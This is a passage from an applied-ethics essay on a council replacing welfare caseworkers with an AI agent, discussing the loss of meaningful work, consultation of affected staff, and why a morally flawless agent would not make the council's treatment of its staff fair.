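### The loss of meaningful work

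Money may not replace everything the caseworkers lose. *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2020) begins with Lee Sedol, a Go champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016 and retired in 2019 because he felt he could no longer be the best. Danaher and Nyholm judge an achievement by the value of the result, how much it depended on the person rather than luck, what the person put into it, and how voluntary it was. A caseworker who realised that a bank letter could lead a violent man to his wife, and found another way to check the account, achieved something by all four measures.

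An agent that takes over the whole job ends such achievements at the fund. Keeping some caseworkers may not preserve these achievements either. Danaher and Nyholm distinguish supervising a machine from following its orders, as when an algorithm plans a warehouse worker's route. A caseworker who approves whatever the agent recommends is called a supervisor but contributes little more than the warehouse worker. Employers could try to make up for this with more autonomy, training or a better sense of community, but Danaher and Nyholm concede that these may seem empty if the work itself is trivial.

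Forbidding every deployment that makes work less meaningful would be too strict. The philosopher Richard Arneson objected that a right to meaningful work favours people who care about job satisfaction over people who prefer other things, such as free time. Applicants also shouldn't have to wait longer for food money so that caseworkers can have interesting cases. But if two arrangements serve applicants equally well, the council has good reason to choose the one in which caseworkers handle the difficult applications themselves.

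### A say for those affected

The hotel company Marriott agreed with its workers' union to give 165 days' notice before introducing automation, and to train workers whose hours fell as a result, according to the Aspen Institute. The caseworkers could reasonably ask for a similar agreement. They would bear most of the burden of the change, and they know things about the job that a supplier doesn't, such as which remarks in the comments box are cause for concern. Applicants should have a say too, since they will depend on the result.

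The caseworkers can have a say without having a veto, which would let twelve people block a better service for thousands. If the council listens to them, answers their objections and still decides to use the agent, they may be disappointed, but they haven't been ignored.

Consultation is easier to justify than compensation as a condition of deployment. Consulting the caseworkers costs little, so the council can rarely claim that it lacks the money. The council also has to consult them before it carries out the decision, whereas it could pay compensation a year late with interest. Only a real emergency, such as a sudden flood that left thousands of people without food, would justify acting before consulting them.

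### How a perfect agent could fail these conditions

Suppose an agent never makes a moral mistake. It pays the father whose boiler has failed, finds a safe way to check the woman's account, and gets help to the man who wrote that none of it will matter after the weekend. The council installs it on a Sunday. On Monday, eleven caseworkers find that their passwords no longer work, although each has a letter promising a job until 2030. The council gives them no notice, training or money, and local benefits are too low to live on. The twelfth stays and spends her days approving letters she has no time to read.

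The council has failed every condition discussed here, and improving the agent would not change that, because these conditions concern how the council treats its staff, whereas moral competence for this role concerns how the agent treats applicants. A better agent could even leave the staff worse off, because the council would have less reason to keep anyone for the difficult cases. Treating the staff generously would not excuse a bad agent either. If the council compensated all twelve caseworkers in full but used an agent that sent the woman's bank statements to her husband's address, it would still have wronged her.
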